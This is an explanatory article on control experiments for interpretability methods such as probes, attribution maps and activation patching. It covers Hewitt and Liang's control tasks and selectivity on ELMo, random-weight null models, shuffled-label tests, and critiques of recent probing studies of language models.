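# Controls for Probing and Attribution Methods: Random Labels, Randomised Weights and Altered Prompts

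## Why do probes, attribution maps and patching need controls?

Interpretability research studies how a neural network turns an input into an output. Its methods produce accuracy scores, coloured maps and diagrams of components, which researchers take as evidence that a network has learned a piece of knowledge or carries out some step of a calculation. But several of these methods also produce convincing results on networks that have learned nothing of the kind. A control repeats the analysis with one part of the setup deliberately destroyed and everything else kept the same, to show how much of the original result would have appeared without that part.

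### Networks, and three ways to look inside them

A neural network is a calculation done in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using adjustable numbers called weights, and passes a new list to the next layer. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them over many examples until the outputs are close to the desired ones. People fix the architecture, meaning the number of layers and the connections between them, before training begins, so whatever the network learns from its data ends up in its weights. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, conclude that a useful explanation of a network should depend on those weights.

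As Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) describe in *PatchLens*, a language model splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (one version of the Llama model needs four for "Colosseum"). It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and refines that vector layer by layer until the last layer predicts the next token. The numbers inside the network are called activations, and the vector of activations for all or part of an input at a given layer is called a representation. Researchers need tools to interpret these vectors because nobody can do so just by looking at the numbers.

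A probe is a small supervised model trained to predict a property from a network's representations. Suppose a network sorts film reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones. A researcher runs sentences through it, saves the vector for each word, and trains a probe to tell from the vector alone whether the word is a noun, a verb or something else. The researcher then tests the probe on held-out data, meaning examples not used in its training. If the probe does well, researchers usually conclude that the network has learned about parts of speech. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, asks what to make of a probe that scores 87.8, since nobody can call that number high or low without something to compare it to.

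An attribution map gives each part of an input a score for how much it mattered to the output. For a photograph that a network labels "dog", the map might light up the pixels of the muzzle and ears and leave the lawn dark. Maps of images also go by the name of saliency maps. Many methods get their scores from the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if one input value changed slightly. Adebayo and colleagues illustrate this with a network reduced to two inputs and two weights:

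f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The gradient with respect to x₁ is w₁, and with respect to x₂ it is w₂, so the explanation is the pair (w₁, w₂). Changing the weights therefore changes the explanation. Experiments are needed to determine whether this still holds for a real network with millions of weights, and for methods that process the gradient further.

Activation patching copies an activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another and measures the change in output. In an example from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), the researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and, partway through, overwrites one activation with the saved one. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carried information about which landmark the prompt names. The researcher repeats this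 for every layer or component of interest. Ablation is a related but blunter technique that removes a component from the calculation, for instance by setting its activations to zero.

### The dead salmon

Neuroscientists had trouble with convincing false results well before interpretability researchers did. Their best-known demonstration of the problem used a dead salmon and functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygenation as a sign of brain activity. fMRI divides the scanned volume into small cubes called voxels, some 130,000 in a typical scan, and the analysis runs a statistical test on each. In the conference poster *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) report scanning the salmon while showing it photographs of people in social situations and asking it what emotion each person was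 feeling. According to Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience*, the scan began as an equipment test, and the data went unused until one of the team wanted material for a seminar on how to analyse fMRI.

For each voxel, the team compared the signal during the photographs with the signal during rest, and counted the voxel as active if the difference had a p-value below 0.001. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large when there is no real effect. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 met this threshold, including a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity. In the 2010 journal version, Bennett and colleagues also report a smaller cluster in the spinal column. The study only compared photographs with rest and did not use the fish's voxels to predict social emotions, as later retellings tend to claim.

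The analysis did not correct for multiple comparisons. At a threshold of one in a thousand, 8,064 tests should yield about eight false positives from noise alone. Neighbouring voxels also share much of their noise, partly because the processing smooths the image, so false positives tend to form clumps that look like a brain region. Bennett and colleagues then ran the same comparison with two standard corrections. One limits the probability of any false positive across all the tests, and the other limits the expected share of false positives among the voxels that pass. Neither correction left any active voxels, even with the limit relaxed from 5% to 25%.

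Most of the neuroimaging studies that Bennett and colleagues counted had corrected for multiple comparisons: 193 of 260 relevant studies in the journal *NeuroImage* in 2008, and 15 of 25 in a smaller journal on social neuroscience. Bennett told Live science, for *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People*, that the poster was for the minority who did not. Scientific American, relying on the researchers' account, reports that the uncorrected share had dropped from between 25% and 40% to about 10% by the time the study won its Ig Nobel prize, though nobody can say how much of that drop the salmon study caused.

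The dead salmon was in effect a control, because it went through the same scanner, photographs and statistics as a human subject but had no living brain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the name "dead salmon" for any case in which a full analysis of a system known to lack the relevant mechanism still returns an explanation. Such a system is called a null model. In the paper's small example, the null model is BERT, a well-known language model, with all its weights randomised. A probe on it still predicts the sentiment of film reviews with nontrivial accuracy.

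The same paper points out a limit to the comparison with the salmon. A standard statistical correction was enough to remove the salmon's voxels from the results. In a neural network, an effect can be far too large to be due to chance and still be no larger than the effect in an untrained network. Detecting this requires running the untrained network, because better statistics on the original result won't reveal it.

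### How a positive result arises without the mechanism

One possibility is that a result comes from the method rather than the network. A probe is itself trained, and *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) records the worry that a large one may "learn the task", so that a high score reflects the probe's ability and is weak evidence about the network. Even a linear probe, which only weighs the numbers in a vector and adds them up, can fit any assignment of two labels to 1,001 vectors of 1,000 numbers, including nonsense labels, unless the points lie in some special arrangement. Testing on held-out data catches much of this, but it is less effective for language because the same words recur. A probe that has seen "table" labelled as a noun in training will also get it right in held-out sentences, using only the word's identity from the representation.

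The answer may also already be in the input, or come from the architecture. Most occurrences of "the" are articles, so any network that passes on a word's identity, trained or untrained, passes on most of what a probe needs to name its part of speech. Attribution maps have a similar problem. An edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness, will outline the dog in any photograph of a dog. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) notes, crediting Adebayo and colleagues, that such a map can look coherent and have no connection with the model's decision. The architecture of many image networks favours such outlines, because each unit in the early layers responds to a small patch of the picture whatever its weights are.

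Then there is search. A researcher who tries every layer, or several hundred directions, or a few dozen prompts, and reports the best, has given chance that many opportunities. If each of m independent tests has a probability α of a false positive, the probability of at least one is

1 − (1 − α)^m

If no layer has a real effect, twelve independent tests at α = 0.05, one per layer, give a 46% chance of at least one false positive. The true figure will usually be lower because adjacent layers resemble each other. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) raises the same problem with intervention studies, using the example of 512 uncorrected interventions, which would produce about 26 false positives at α = 0.05 if none had a real effect. Searching for the best layer also inflates estimates of real effects, a problem Bennett and colleagues distinguish from false positives. The highest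 score is partly due to luck, so it will be too high if it is measured on the same data used to select the layer. The remedy is to choose the layer on one part of the data and measure it on another.

### What a control breaks and what it keeps

A placebo pill looks and tastes like the real treatment and comes with the same attention from the doctor, but it lacks the drug. Epidemiologists call the equivalent in their data a negative control. *Negative controls and how to use them*, a guidance paper, defines this as a variable that has no causal tie to the exposure or outcome under study but shares a similar structure of bias with the real comparison. The shared bias matters because a control without the original's weaknesses can show no effect even when those weaknesses produced the original result. If the worry is that a large probe memorises, the control needs an equally large probe, trained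 on as much data for as long. The guidance paper also recommends settling in advance what would count as a null result, since it is easy to explain away an awkward result afterwards. Economists and political scientists use the term placebo tests, which *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* describes as checks for an association that should be absent if the design is sound.

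A control can break any of several links in the study of a network. The weights turn an input into representations, the researcher selects something to examine, and a score compares the outcome with labels or with the network's output. The researcher may examine a layer, a direction (a line through the space of activations that the researcher associates with a concept) or a circuit (a subset of components said to carry out a behaviour).

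| Control | Breaks | Keeps | Can exclude | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | The tie between examples and their labels | Network, representations, probe | The probe learned the task unaided | The answer was in the input |
| Random weights | Everything training put into the network | Inputs, architecture, method | The answer was in the input or the architecture | Whether the network uses the property |
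| Altered prompt | One piece of information in the input | Network, rest of the prompt | The effect came from what both prompts share | Whether other prompts would agree |
| Random direction or circuit | The researcher's choice of where to intervene | Network, prompt, size of the intervention | Any disturbance of that size would do | Whether training created the effect |

Random labels are a weaker control than they seem, because randomising the labels removes their relationship to both the network's representations and the raw input. A result that depends entirely on the input will therefore easily exceed the random-label baseline.

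The table has no separate row for search because the first, second and fourth controls can each account for it, provided the researcher repeats the whole search every time. If a researcher tries probes on twelve layers with the real labels, they must also try all twelve with each set of shuffled labels and compare the best scores. The share of shuffled repeats that do at least as well as the real labels is then, after a small adjustment, a p-value. Similarly, comparing the best of 500 candidate directions with a single random direction is unfair, because the candidates had 500 chances to score well.

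The choice of altered prompt determines what a patching experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts finds components that process the person's identity. It misses any component that represents that the answer should be a country, because both prompts call for one.

### Decodable, learned, used

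Much of the confusion over these methods comes from three claims that sound alike. A property is decodable if a probe can predict it from the network's representations on held-out data. It is learned if training put it there, so that a probe can predict it better from the trained network's representations than from those of the same architecture with random weights. The network uses the property if changing the part of the representation that encodes it changes the network's behaviour.

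A probe on its own supports only the first claim. Belinkov explains that the network is trained on its own task and then used only to produce vectors, from which the probe learns a different task. This second step does not involve the network's own predictions, so the probe's score cannot show whether they depend on the property. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), give the example of whether a sentence contains the letter c. This may well be decodable from a representation, although few tasks would require it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* classes the mistake of inferring that a property is computed because it is decodable as a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim made, which more data cannot fix.

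Evidence that a network uses some information does not show that it learned to do so in training. A patch can also change the output of an untrained network, because its later layers compute from the output of earlier ones. Interventions therefore need a comparison with a random-weights network as much as probes do.

Failing to find a property also doesn't show that the network ignores it. Lincroft and colleagues make this point about the logit lens, which translates intermediate activations into the words they come closest to. Information that later layers rely on may never appear among the top-ranked words. Similarly, a linear probe may find nothing even though the network uses the property, since later layers can combine activations in ways that a weighted sum cannot.

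## What does a probe trained on random labels reveal?

A probe can get many parts of speech right just by memorising the tag each word had in training. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed measuring how well a probe can memorise by training it again on random labels.

### One random label per word

The method relies on the difference between a word type and a word token. A type is a distinct word, such as "run", and a token is one occurrence of it in a text. A control task has the same inputs and the same possible labels as the real task, but each type gets a fixed random label. For part-of-speech tagging, the steps are:

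1. List every word type in the corpus.
2. For each type, draw one tag at random, independently of all the other types.
3. Give that tag to every token of the type, in the training data and the held-out data alike, whatever the sentence.
4. Train a probe of the same design on the same representations with the new tags, and score it on the held-out data.
5. Subtract this score from the probe's score on the real tags.

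The result is the probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose "run" is randomly assigned the tag "preposition". In the real annotation, "run" is a verb in "they run every morning" and a noun in "a morning run", but in the control task it is a preposition in both. Grammar doesn't predict this tag, so a probe must identify the word from its vector and have memorised the tag during training. A probe that can do this for most words could have handled much of the real task the same way, because most words nearly always have the same real tag. Hewitt and Liang therefore prefer a probe that scores high on the real task and low on the control task, which they call selective.

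They require a control task to have both structure, meaning that the label depends only on the word type, and randomness, meaning an independent draw for each type. Without structure, every token would get a fresh random label, and "run" might be a preposition in one sentence and a numeral in the next. Nothing a probe memorised in training would help on held-out data, so small and large probes alike would score at chance and the researcher would learn nothing about their capacity to memorise. (Researchers do shuffle labels example by example, but to test a different claim.)

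If the labels followed a rule, such as the word's first letter or its most common real tag, the network might well encode that property, and a high control score could come from the representation. Random labels rule this out because learning that "table" has the tag "adverb" does not help the probe tag "chair", so it has to memorise each word separately.

The part-of-speech version uses the 45 tags of the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of annotated English text. Hewitt and Liang draw tags at random in proportion to their frequency in the real data, so the two tasks have a similar mix of labels.

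Hewitt and Liang's second control task concerns dependencies, the grammatical links between words. The real task is to pick the word that each word attaches to. In "the red car", for example, "red" attaches to "car". For the control task, they draw one of three rules for each word type, with equal probability: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. If the rule for "red" is the last word, every "red" in the corpus attaches to the last word of its sentence. The rules avoid fixed positions such as "word 12" because shorter sentences have no twelfth word.

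### The ceiling on control accuracy

No probe can memorise a label for a word it never saw in training. If s is the share of held-out tokens whose type occurs in the training data, and c is the accuracy of guessing on the rest, the highest score a probe can expect on the control task is

ceiling = s + (1 − s) × c

Suppose 950 of 1,000 held-out tokens belong to word types seen in training. A probe that has memorised the tag of every training type gets all 950 right. For the other 50, it can do no better than guess the most frequent tag, as *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out. If that guess is right 14% of the time, it adds 7 correct answers, and the probe's maximum accuracy is 95.7%. If only 700 of the 1,000 tokens belong to seen types, the guesses add 42 correct answers and the maximum is 74.2%.

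Suppose the probe gets 92% of the real tags right in both corpora and reaches the ceiling on both control tasks. Its selectivity is then −3.7 in the first corpus and 17.8 in the second. The 21.5-point difference comes entirely from how much vocabulary the training and held-out data share. Selectivity is therefore hard to compare across corpora, and a negative value does not mean that the representation lacks the property.

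If the two sets share no word types, the ceiling falls to c and the control task has no memorisation to detect. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count letters in words, omits control tasks for this reason. Each probe predicts how often one letter occurs in a word, and no word type in its training data appears in the validation or test data.

*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) probes the Pythia language models on twelve main tasks. In seven of them, including part-of-speech tagging, the training and test data share word types, so a control probe can score well from memory. The other five concern statistics of words and short word sequences, such as how common they are, and their training and test data contain different words or sequences. A control probe cannot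 use what it memorised on that test data, so there is little memorisation to correct for by subtracting its score.

### Probes on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang tested the method on ELMo, a language model from 2018. ELMo first builds a vector for each word from its letters, without using the rest of the sentence. Two further layers then process the sentence in both directions and adjust each vector to its context. Most of the experiments use the first of these two layers, called layer 1, which earlier work had found most useful for a wide range of tasks.

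For parts of speech, they compared a linear probe with two multi-layer perceptrons, small neural networks with one or two hidden layers between input and output. A hidden layer lets the probe combine features in ways that a weighted sum cannot. For dependencies, they replaced the linear probe with a bilinear one, which scores a pair of words by multiplying each number in one word's vector by each number in the other's and adding up the products, each with a learned weight. The hidden layers had 1,000 units by default. The table gives accuracies in per cent and selectivities in points. Because of rounding, some selectivities differ by 0.1 from the difference between the listed accuracies.

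| Setting | Probe | Tags: real | Tags: control | Tags: selectivity | Links: real | Links: control | Links: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Linear / bilinear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Default | One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Default | Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |
| Dropout of 0.4 | Linear / bilinear | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
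| Dropout of 0.4 | One hidden layer | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 | 93.8 | 93.1 | 0.7 |
| Dropout of 0.4 | Two hidden layers | 97.4 | 94.1 | 3.4 | 94.7 | 93.5 | 1.3 |
| Chosen for selectivity | Linear / bilinear | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 | 91.0 | 83.1 | 7.9 |
| Chosen for selectivity | One hidden layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |
| Chosen for selectivity | Two hidden layers | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 | 92.8 | 89.8 | 3.0 |

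On real part-of-speech tags, the linear probe and the probe with one hidden layer score almost the same, 97.2% and 97.3%. On random tags they score 71.2% and 92.8%. Accuracy on real tags alone would give a researcher no reason to choose between them, even though the probe with the hidden layer can memorise nearly the whole vocabulary. Its extra 0.1 percentage points on real tags could easily come from that capacity. The linear probe also memorises to some extent, since it gets most of the random tags right.

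On dependencies, adding hidden layers raises real accuracy by more, from 89.0 to 92.3 or 93.9, and selectivity is close to zero. The probe with one hidden layer does slightly better on the random rules than on real grammar. The control task is probably easier here because a word type has only three possible rules, against 45 possible tags, so these selectivities shouldn't be compared directly with the part-of-speech ones. Hewitt and Liang's text gives the default bilinear probe a selectivity of 16.7, but their table lists that figure for the version with dropout. Both the table and their separate comparison of layers give the default probe 6.7.

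### Making a probe memorise less

Dropout, which sets a random share of a probe's inputs or hidden units to zero during training, was the most popular way to regularise probes at the time. No dropout rate between 0.2 and 0.8 consistently helped the probes with hidden layers. At a rate of 0.4, their part-of-speech selectivity fell slightly, from 4.5 to 4.1 with one hidden layer and from 4.2 to 3.4 with two. Dropout did help the linear and bilinear probes. It lowered the bilinear probe's accuracy on the control task by almost nine points and raised its accuracy on the real task by 1.4, so the usual summary that dropout does not work applies only to multi-layer perceptrons.

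Shrinking the hidden layer worked much better. Cutting it from 1,000 units to 10 reduced the one-hidden-layer probe from about 1.07 million weights to fewer than 11,000. Accuracy on real tags fell by only 0.1 points, to 97.2, while control accuracy fell from 92.8 to 80.6. The task evidently needs far fewer than 1,000 units.

Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, was more useful for dependencies. It raised the selectivity of the one-hidden-layer probe from −0.7 to 6.2 and lowered its accuracy on the real task by 1.8 points. But the right amount was hard to guess in advance, and Hewitt and Liang found no method that worked over a broad range of settings. Stopping training early had little effect on part-of-speech selectivity, though it helped the dependency probes with hidden layers.

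Hewitt and Liang cut the training data from 39,832 sentences to 4,000 and then to 400, reasoning that a probe needs fewer examples to learn a general rule than to memorise random labels for thousands of separate words. Selectivity on parts of speech rose as expected, but accuracy on dependencies dropped too far for the method to be useful there. Part of the gain on parts of speech arose because a smaller training set contains fewer word types. More of the held-out words are then new to the probe, which lowers the highest control accuracy it can reach.

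Hewitt and Liang chose the settings in the last three rows of the table by hand and report scores on the same development data, so those figures are slightly inflated. This effect is too small to explain a rise in selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6. The linear and bilinear probes were still the most selective after tuning, but on dependencies the tuned probe with two hidden layers was more accurate than the bilinear one (92.8 to 91.0). Hewitt and Liang infer that a bilinear probe cannot extract some of the information about sentence structure, and accept that a researcher may sometimes prefer the less selective probe for that reason.

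Hewitt and Liang also trained ten linear probes and ten one-hidden-layer probes on real tags, then read through the errors to see whether the two kinds made different mistakes. The hidden-layer probes were better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases such as "rental equipment". But they often labelled "Systems" in the company name "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, where the correct tag is singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the hidden-layer probe detects the plural ending and the proper name separately and combines them into a category that the representation did not supply. This is a hypothesis based on manual inspection, but it shows how a probe could add a distinction of its own without memorising any word.

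### Which layer knows more grammar?

Researchers often run the same probe on every layer of a network and take the layer with the highest accuracy to be the one that represents the property best. Several studies had concluded in this way that ELMo's layer 1 was better for parts of speech than layer 2. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was also more accurate on layer 1 (97.2, against 96.6 on layer 2), but its selectivity was higher on layer 2 (31.4, against 26.0 on layer 1). The probe with one hidden layer showed the same pattern, with accuracy falling from 97.3 on layer 1 to 97.0 on layer 2 and selectivity rising from 4.5 to 8.8.

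In Hewitt and Liang's table, the results for dependencies show higher selectivity on layer 2 than on layer 1 only for the probe with a hidden layer, which improves from −1.0 to 1.4. The bilinear probe's selectivity falls from 6.7 to 6.2, although Hewitt and Liang describe layer 2's advantage in selectivity as consistent across probes and tasks.

Their explanation is that probes use word identity as a clue to part of speech. Layer 1 is closer to the original word vectors, so a probe can identify the word more easily. Layer 1's 0.6-point lead may therefore reflect better access to the word's identity rather than a better representation of its part of speech.

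From layer 1 to layer 2, the linear probe's control accuracy falls by 6.0 points, from 71.2 to 65.2, while its real accuracy falls by 0.6. Layer 2's higher selectivity therefore comes entirely from random labels being harder to memorise there, which fits the claim that word identity fades with depth. Control accuracy thus depends on the representation as well as the probe, as *Probing via Prompting* (2022) also found, and researchers disagree about whether selectivity is then the right measure.

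Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, reran the part-of-speech experiment on the test data with a probe that had two hidden layers, and added layer 0, the word vectors that don't depend on context. Control accuracy fell from 96.3% on layer 0 to 91.9% on layer 1 and 89.4% on layer 2, as the vectors included more context. On layer 0 the probe did better with random tags than with real ones, for which it scored 93.7%. A layer 0 vector identifies the word well, but it is the same whether "run" is a noun or a verb.

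There is good evidence that layer 1 makes words easier to identify, but weaker evidence that this explains its lead on real tags. The control score comes from a separately trained probe, so it shows that word identity was available, but the probe trained on real tags may not have used it. A direct test would compare the layers only on words absent from the probe's training data, where remembered tags can't help. Another would remove word identity from layer 1 and check whether the lead disappears. Hewitt and Liang report neither test, and they leave open which layer represents parts of speech better.

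For large probes, the difference between layers 1 and 2 may not be real. When Voita and Titov retrained these probes with different random seeds, which set a probe's starting weights, layer 1 scored higher with one seed (97.48 to 97.31) and layer 2 with another (97.48 to 97.38). They did not retrain the linear probe, where the gap between the layers is several times larger, at 0.6.

### Control tasks in later research

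Some researchers run a control task once to check their probe before using it for something else. Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023) did this in *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, which examines whether the language model RoBERTa represents related parts of speech in overlapping ways. Their probe scored 96% on real tags and 63% on random ones. They took this 33-point gap as a sign that the probe was not too powerful, because accepted probes had similar gaps. The comparison is loose, since their corpus differed from the one used for those probes and had its own ceiling.

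Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, used selectivity as their main measure for part-of-speech probes. They tested seven multilingual models, some trained on languages worldwide and others built for or adapted to African languages. They assigned a random tag to each distinct word in MasakhaPOS, a collection of tagged text in African languages, again drawing tags in proportion to their real frequency. Then they trained a probe with one hidden layer of 50 units on every layer of every model. The table shows the lowest and highest selectivity among the seven models for each language, using each model's best layer.

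| Language | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Igbo | −0.82 (AfriBERTa) | 7.62 (AfroXLMR-large) |
| Swahili | 16.39 (XLM-R-base) | 23.64 (AfroLM) |
| Hausa | 9.76 (Nguni-XLMR-large) | 26.55 (AfroLM) |
| Naija Pidgin | 14.55 (AfriBERTa) | 27.28 (AfroLM) |
| Luganda | 18.85 (AfriBERTa) | 27.98 (AfroLM) |
| isiXhosa | 30.87 (AfriBERTa) | 43.13 (Nguni-XLMR-large) |

Comparisons within a language are the most informative, because all seven models are then tested on the same words and random tags. AfroXLMR-large, a version of XLM-R-large adapted to African languages, beats the original in all six languages, which suggests that this adaptation helps.

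Differences in selectivity between languages are harder to interpret. AfriBERTa has a selectivity of 30.87 in isiXhosa, higher than any model achieves in the other five languages, even though its training data contained no isiXhosa. AfriBERTa is unlikely to encode more grammar for a language it never saw than AfroLM does for Swahili. A lower ceiling on control accuracy is a likelier explanation. isiXhosa packs prefixes and suffixes into long words, so a text contains many distinct word types and more of the held-out words will be new to the probe. This lowers control accuracy and raises selectivity, regardless of what the model encodes.

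Aduah and Meyer attribute the low figures for Igbo to the models' training data, which contains little from its language family, Volta-Niger. Their own numbers fit this explanation poorly. AfroLM, with 9.7% of its training data from the family, has a selectivity of 3.37, and AfriBERTa, with 7.4%, has −0.82, while XLM-R-base reaches 5.98 with none. The models also differ in size and training method, so these numbers do not refute the explanation, but something else must be involved.

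They also find that selectivity is low in the early layers, rises through the middle layers and levels off in the deeper ones, and they conclude that grammatical information is concentrated in the middle-to-late layers. The ELMo results suggest checking this conclusion against accuracy on the real labels, because selectivity also rises when the representations carry less information about word identity and accuracy on the real labels stays the same.

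The same study includes two tasks for which assigning a random label to each word type does not work. One is identifying names of people and places. These can span several words, as "Cape Town" does, and it is unclear how to extend the labels to such a span. The other is classifying news by topic. A topic belongs to a whole article, so there is no word to attach a random label to. For both tasks, Aduah and Meyer compared the models with untrained networks instead.

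The advantage Hewitt and Liang found for linear probes also appears in newer models. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B, and found that linear probes were on average more selective than probes with a hidden layer. Selectivity was between 40 and 60 points for inflection, such as past tense or plural. For predicting a word's dictionary form ("walk" from "walked"), it was close to zero, even where accuracy was above 80%. Li and Subramani attribute this to surface correlations. But "walked" always has the dictionary form "walk", so the real task, like the control task, has close to one fixed label per word type, and a probe that memorises can do well on both.

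A control task can assign fixed random labels to whatever researchers worry a probe could use as a shortcut. Hewitt and Liang chose words for this reason. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a patch will succeed when it copies an activation from a model's written-out reasoning. Patches from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position an activation came from. One of the study's control tasks therefore gives each position a fixed random label.

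The term "selectivity" is also used for other controls. *Where meaning lives* (2026), a study of how language models represent the psychological properties of words, uses it for the gap between a probe's performance on the true values of those properties and its performance on permuted values.

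## What does shuffling the labels prove, and how is it tested?

In a shuffled-label control, the researcher randomly reassigns the true labels among the individual examples, then retrains the probe and scores it again. Unlike in a control task, the probe can't memorise anything that would help on held-out data. If its score falls to chance, this supports the conclusion that the true labels had some connection with the representations. It doesn't prove that the original probe read the property the researcher had in mind, though researchers often treat it as proof.

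### Why the score falls to chance

Suppose a linear probe is trained on 200 statements, half of them true, each represented by a vector of 4,096 numbers. With so few points in so many dimensions, the probe can generally fit any labelling, so it will reach 100% accuracy on its training data whether the labels are correct or shuffled. Only its accuracy on held-out statements can distinguish the two cases.

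Let π be the share of held-out examples with the label "true", and q the share for which the probe answers "true". If the labels have no connection with the vectors, the probe's expected accuracy is

qπ + (1 − q)(1 − π)

When π is one half, the formula gives one half for every value of q. Probe size does not appear in it, so a linear probe and a large neural network should both score 50% on average. Single shuffles will vary around that average, with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points for 200 held-out examples. So a fall to chance is not evidence that a probe is too small to memorise.

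Chance accuracy depends on the mix of labels. If 80% of the statements are true, a probe that always answers "true" scores 80% however the labels are shuffled. Many studies avoid this problem by reporting balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each class. Others use AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Both measures are 0.5 at chance, whatever the mix of labels.

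### Errors that a shuffle can catch

If a probe beats chance on shuffled labels by more than luck would explain, the procedure is flawed. Suppose a researcher uses all the data to pick the 50 most predictive of 4,096 activations, and only then sets some examples aside for testing. The chosen activations will match the held-out labels partly by luck, and the same will happen with shuffled labels. The control can also reveal that a program scores the probe on the probe's training data, or turns every AUROC of 0.4 into 0.6 by swapping the classes afterwards.

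To catch such errors, the researcher has to shuffle the labels before the first step that uses them and rerun every step from there. Shuffling only the training labels, after picking the activations, would hide the problem in the first example, because the retrained probe would combine the well-chosen activations at random and score about 50%.

Duplicates are harder to catch. If a sentence occurs in both the training and the held-out data, the probe can recall its label. But an ordinary shuffle gives the two copies unrelated labels, so recall no longer helps and the score falls to chance, just as it would without duplicates. To detect them, the researcher has to shuffle by sentence, so that both copies receive the same new label. A probe that recognises the copy will then score above chance.

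Keeping copies on the same side of the train-test split from the start is even better. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* does this for activations from written-out reasoning, because activations from the same chain are very similar. It divides the questions into five parts and scores each part with a probe trained on the other four, so no probe is tested on a chain it was trained on.

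The effect of such near-copies can be small. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) probed the matrix that a language model uses to turn its last vector into a score for every possible next token. The matrix has one row for each token, and the probes had to tell from that row whether the token belonged to a category, such as animals, in the dictionary database WordNet. Keeping variants such as "dog" and "Dog" on the same side of the split lowered median balanced accuracy at the end of training only from 0.874 to 0.841.

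### A fall to chance does not identify the property

Suppose the true statements in a dataset average twelve words and the false ones average nine. A probe that uses only length will do well on the real labels. Shuffling the labels breaks their link to both truth and length, so the probe's score falls to chance. The score of a probe that uses truth would fall in the same way, so the control does not distinguish between the two probes.

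Several papers from 2026 draw the stronger conclusion anyway. *The Ignition Index* (Rahbar, 2026) fits an S-shaped curve to probe accuracy across layers and uses the curve's steepness to measure how suddenly information appears. The average steepness is 113.1 with real labels and 11.8 with shuffled ones. Rahbar concludes from this gap that the measure captures "genuine linguistic structure rather than spurious probe capacity".

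The gap supports neither part of that claim. Shuffled labels bring held-out accuracy down to chance whatever the probe's capacity, and a surface cue that correlates with the real labels could produce the same gap as grammar. The curves are also too steep for the probes to measure. Under Rahbar's own conversion, a steepness of 113.1 means that most of the rise takes place within 0.04 of a layer, and 11.8 means within 0.37, but the probes can't show anything finer than the distance between neighbouring layers.

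Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) make a similar claim about truth in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*. They took 500 questions from the medical exam collection MedQA, paired each with its correct answer and a wrong one, and had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite every pair in four styles: textbook, patient, clinical note and colloquial. They then trained linear probes on four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters to tell correct answers from wrong ones, using the textbook versions of 400 questions. The probes reached a mean AUROC of 0.775 on the textbook versions of the other 100. With shuffled labels, the mean over all layers and styles was 0.488. The researchers conclude that the probe reads "the correctness signal, not spurious structure".

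### How much of a truth signal is answer length?

Mishra and colleagues report in an appendix that Sonnet tended to make correct answers somewhat longer than wrong ones. A classifier that uses only the word count has an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.77 on the rewritten text. Length alone could therefore explain much of the probe's score, a possibility that shuffling the labels did not reveal.

The researchers then retrained and tested the probe on the original MedQA answer options, where the word-count classifier scores 0.52. The probe's mean AUROC across models was 0.653, with a range of 0.611 to 0.705. They conclude that the signal is not an artefact of length. Length cannot explain all of it, but the probe's margin over chance fell 44%, from 0.275 to 0.153. Length may not account for the whole drop, because Sonnet's rewriting could have added other cues that the original options lack.

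This also affects the study's main finding. Mishra and colleagues report that the probe loses 0.21 AUROC when they apply it to MedMCQA, a collection of questions from Indian medical entrance exams. They attribute the drop to how its questions are written, most plausibly to the wrong options. However, they trained the probe on rewritten answers and tested it on MedMCQA answers in their original wording, where word count again scores only 0.52, so the probe lost that cue as well as moving to a different exam.

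A test on 100 MedMCQA items suggests that wording strongly affects the probe's score. The probe scored 0.561 on the original text, 0.559 when Sonnet rewrote only the questions, and 0.727 when Sonnet rewrote the answers too. A fairer comparison between the exams would use the original wording for both training and testing.

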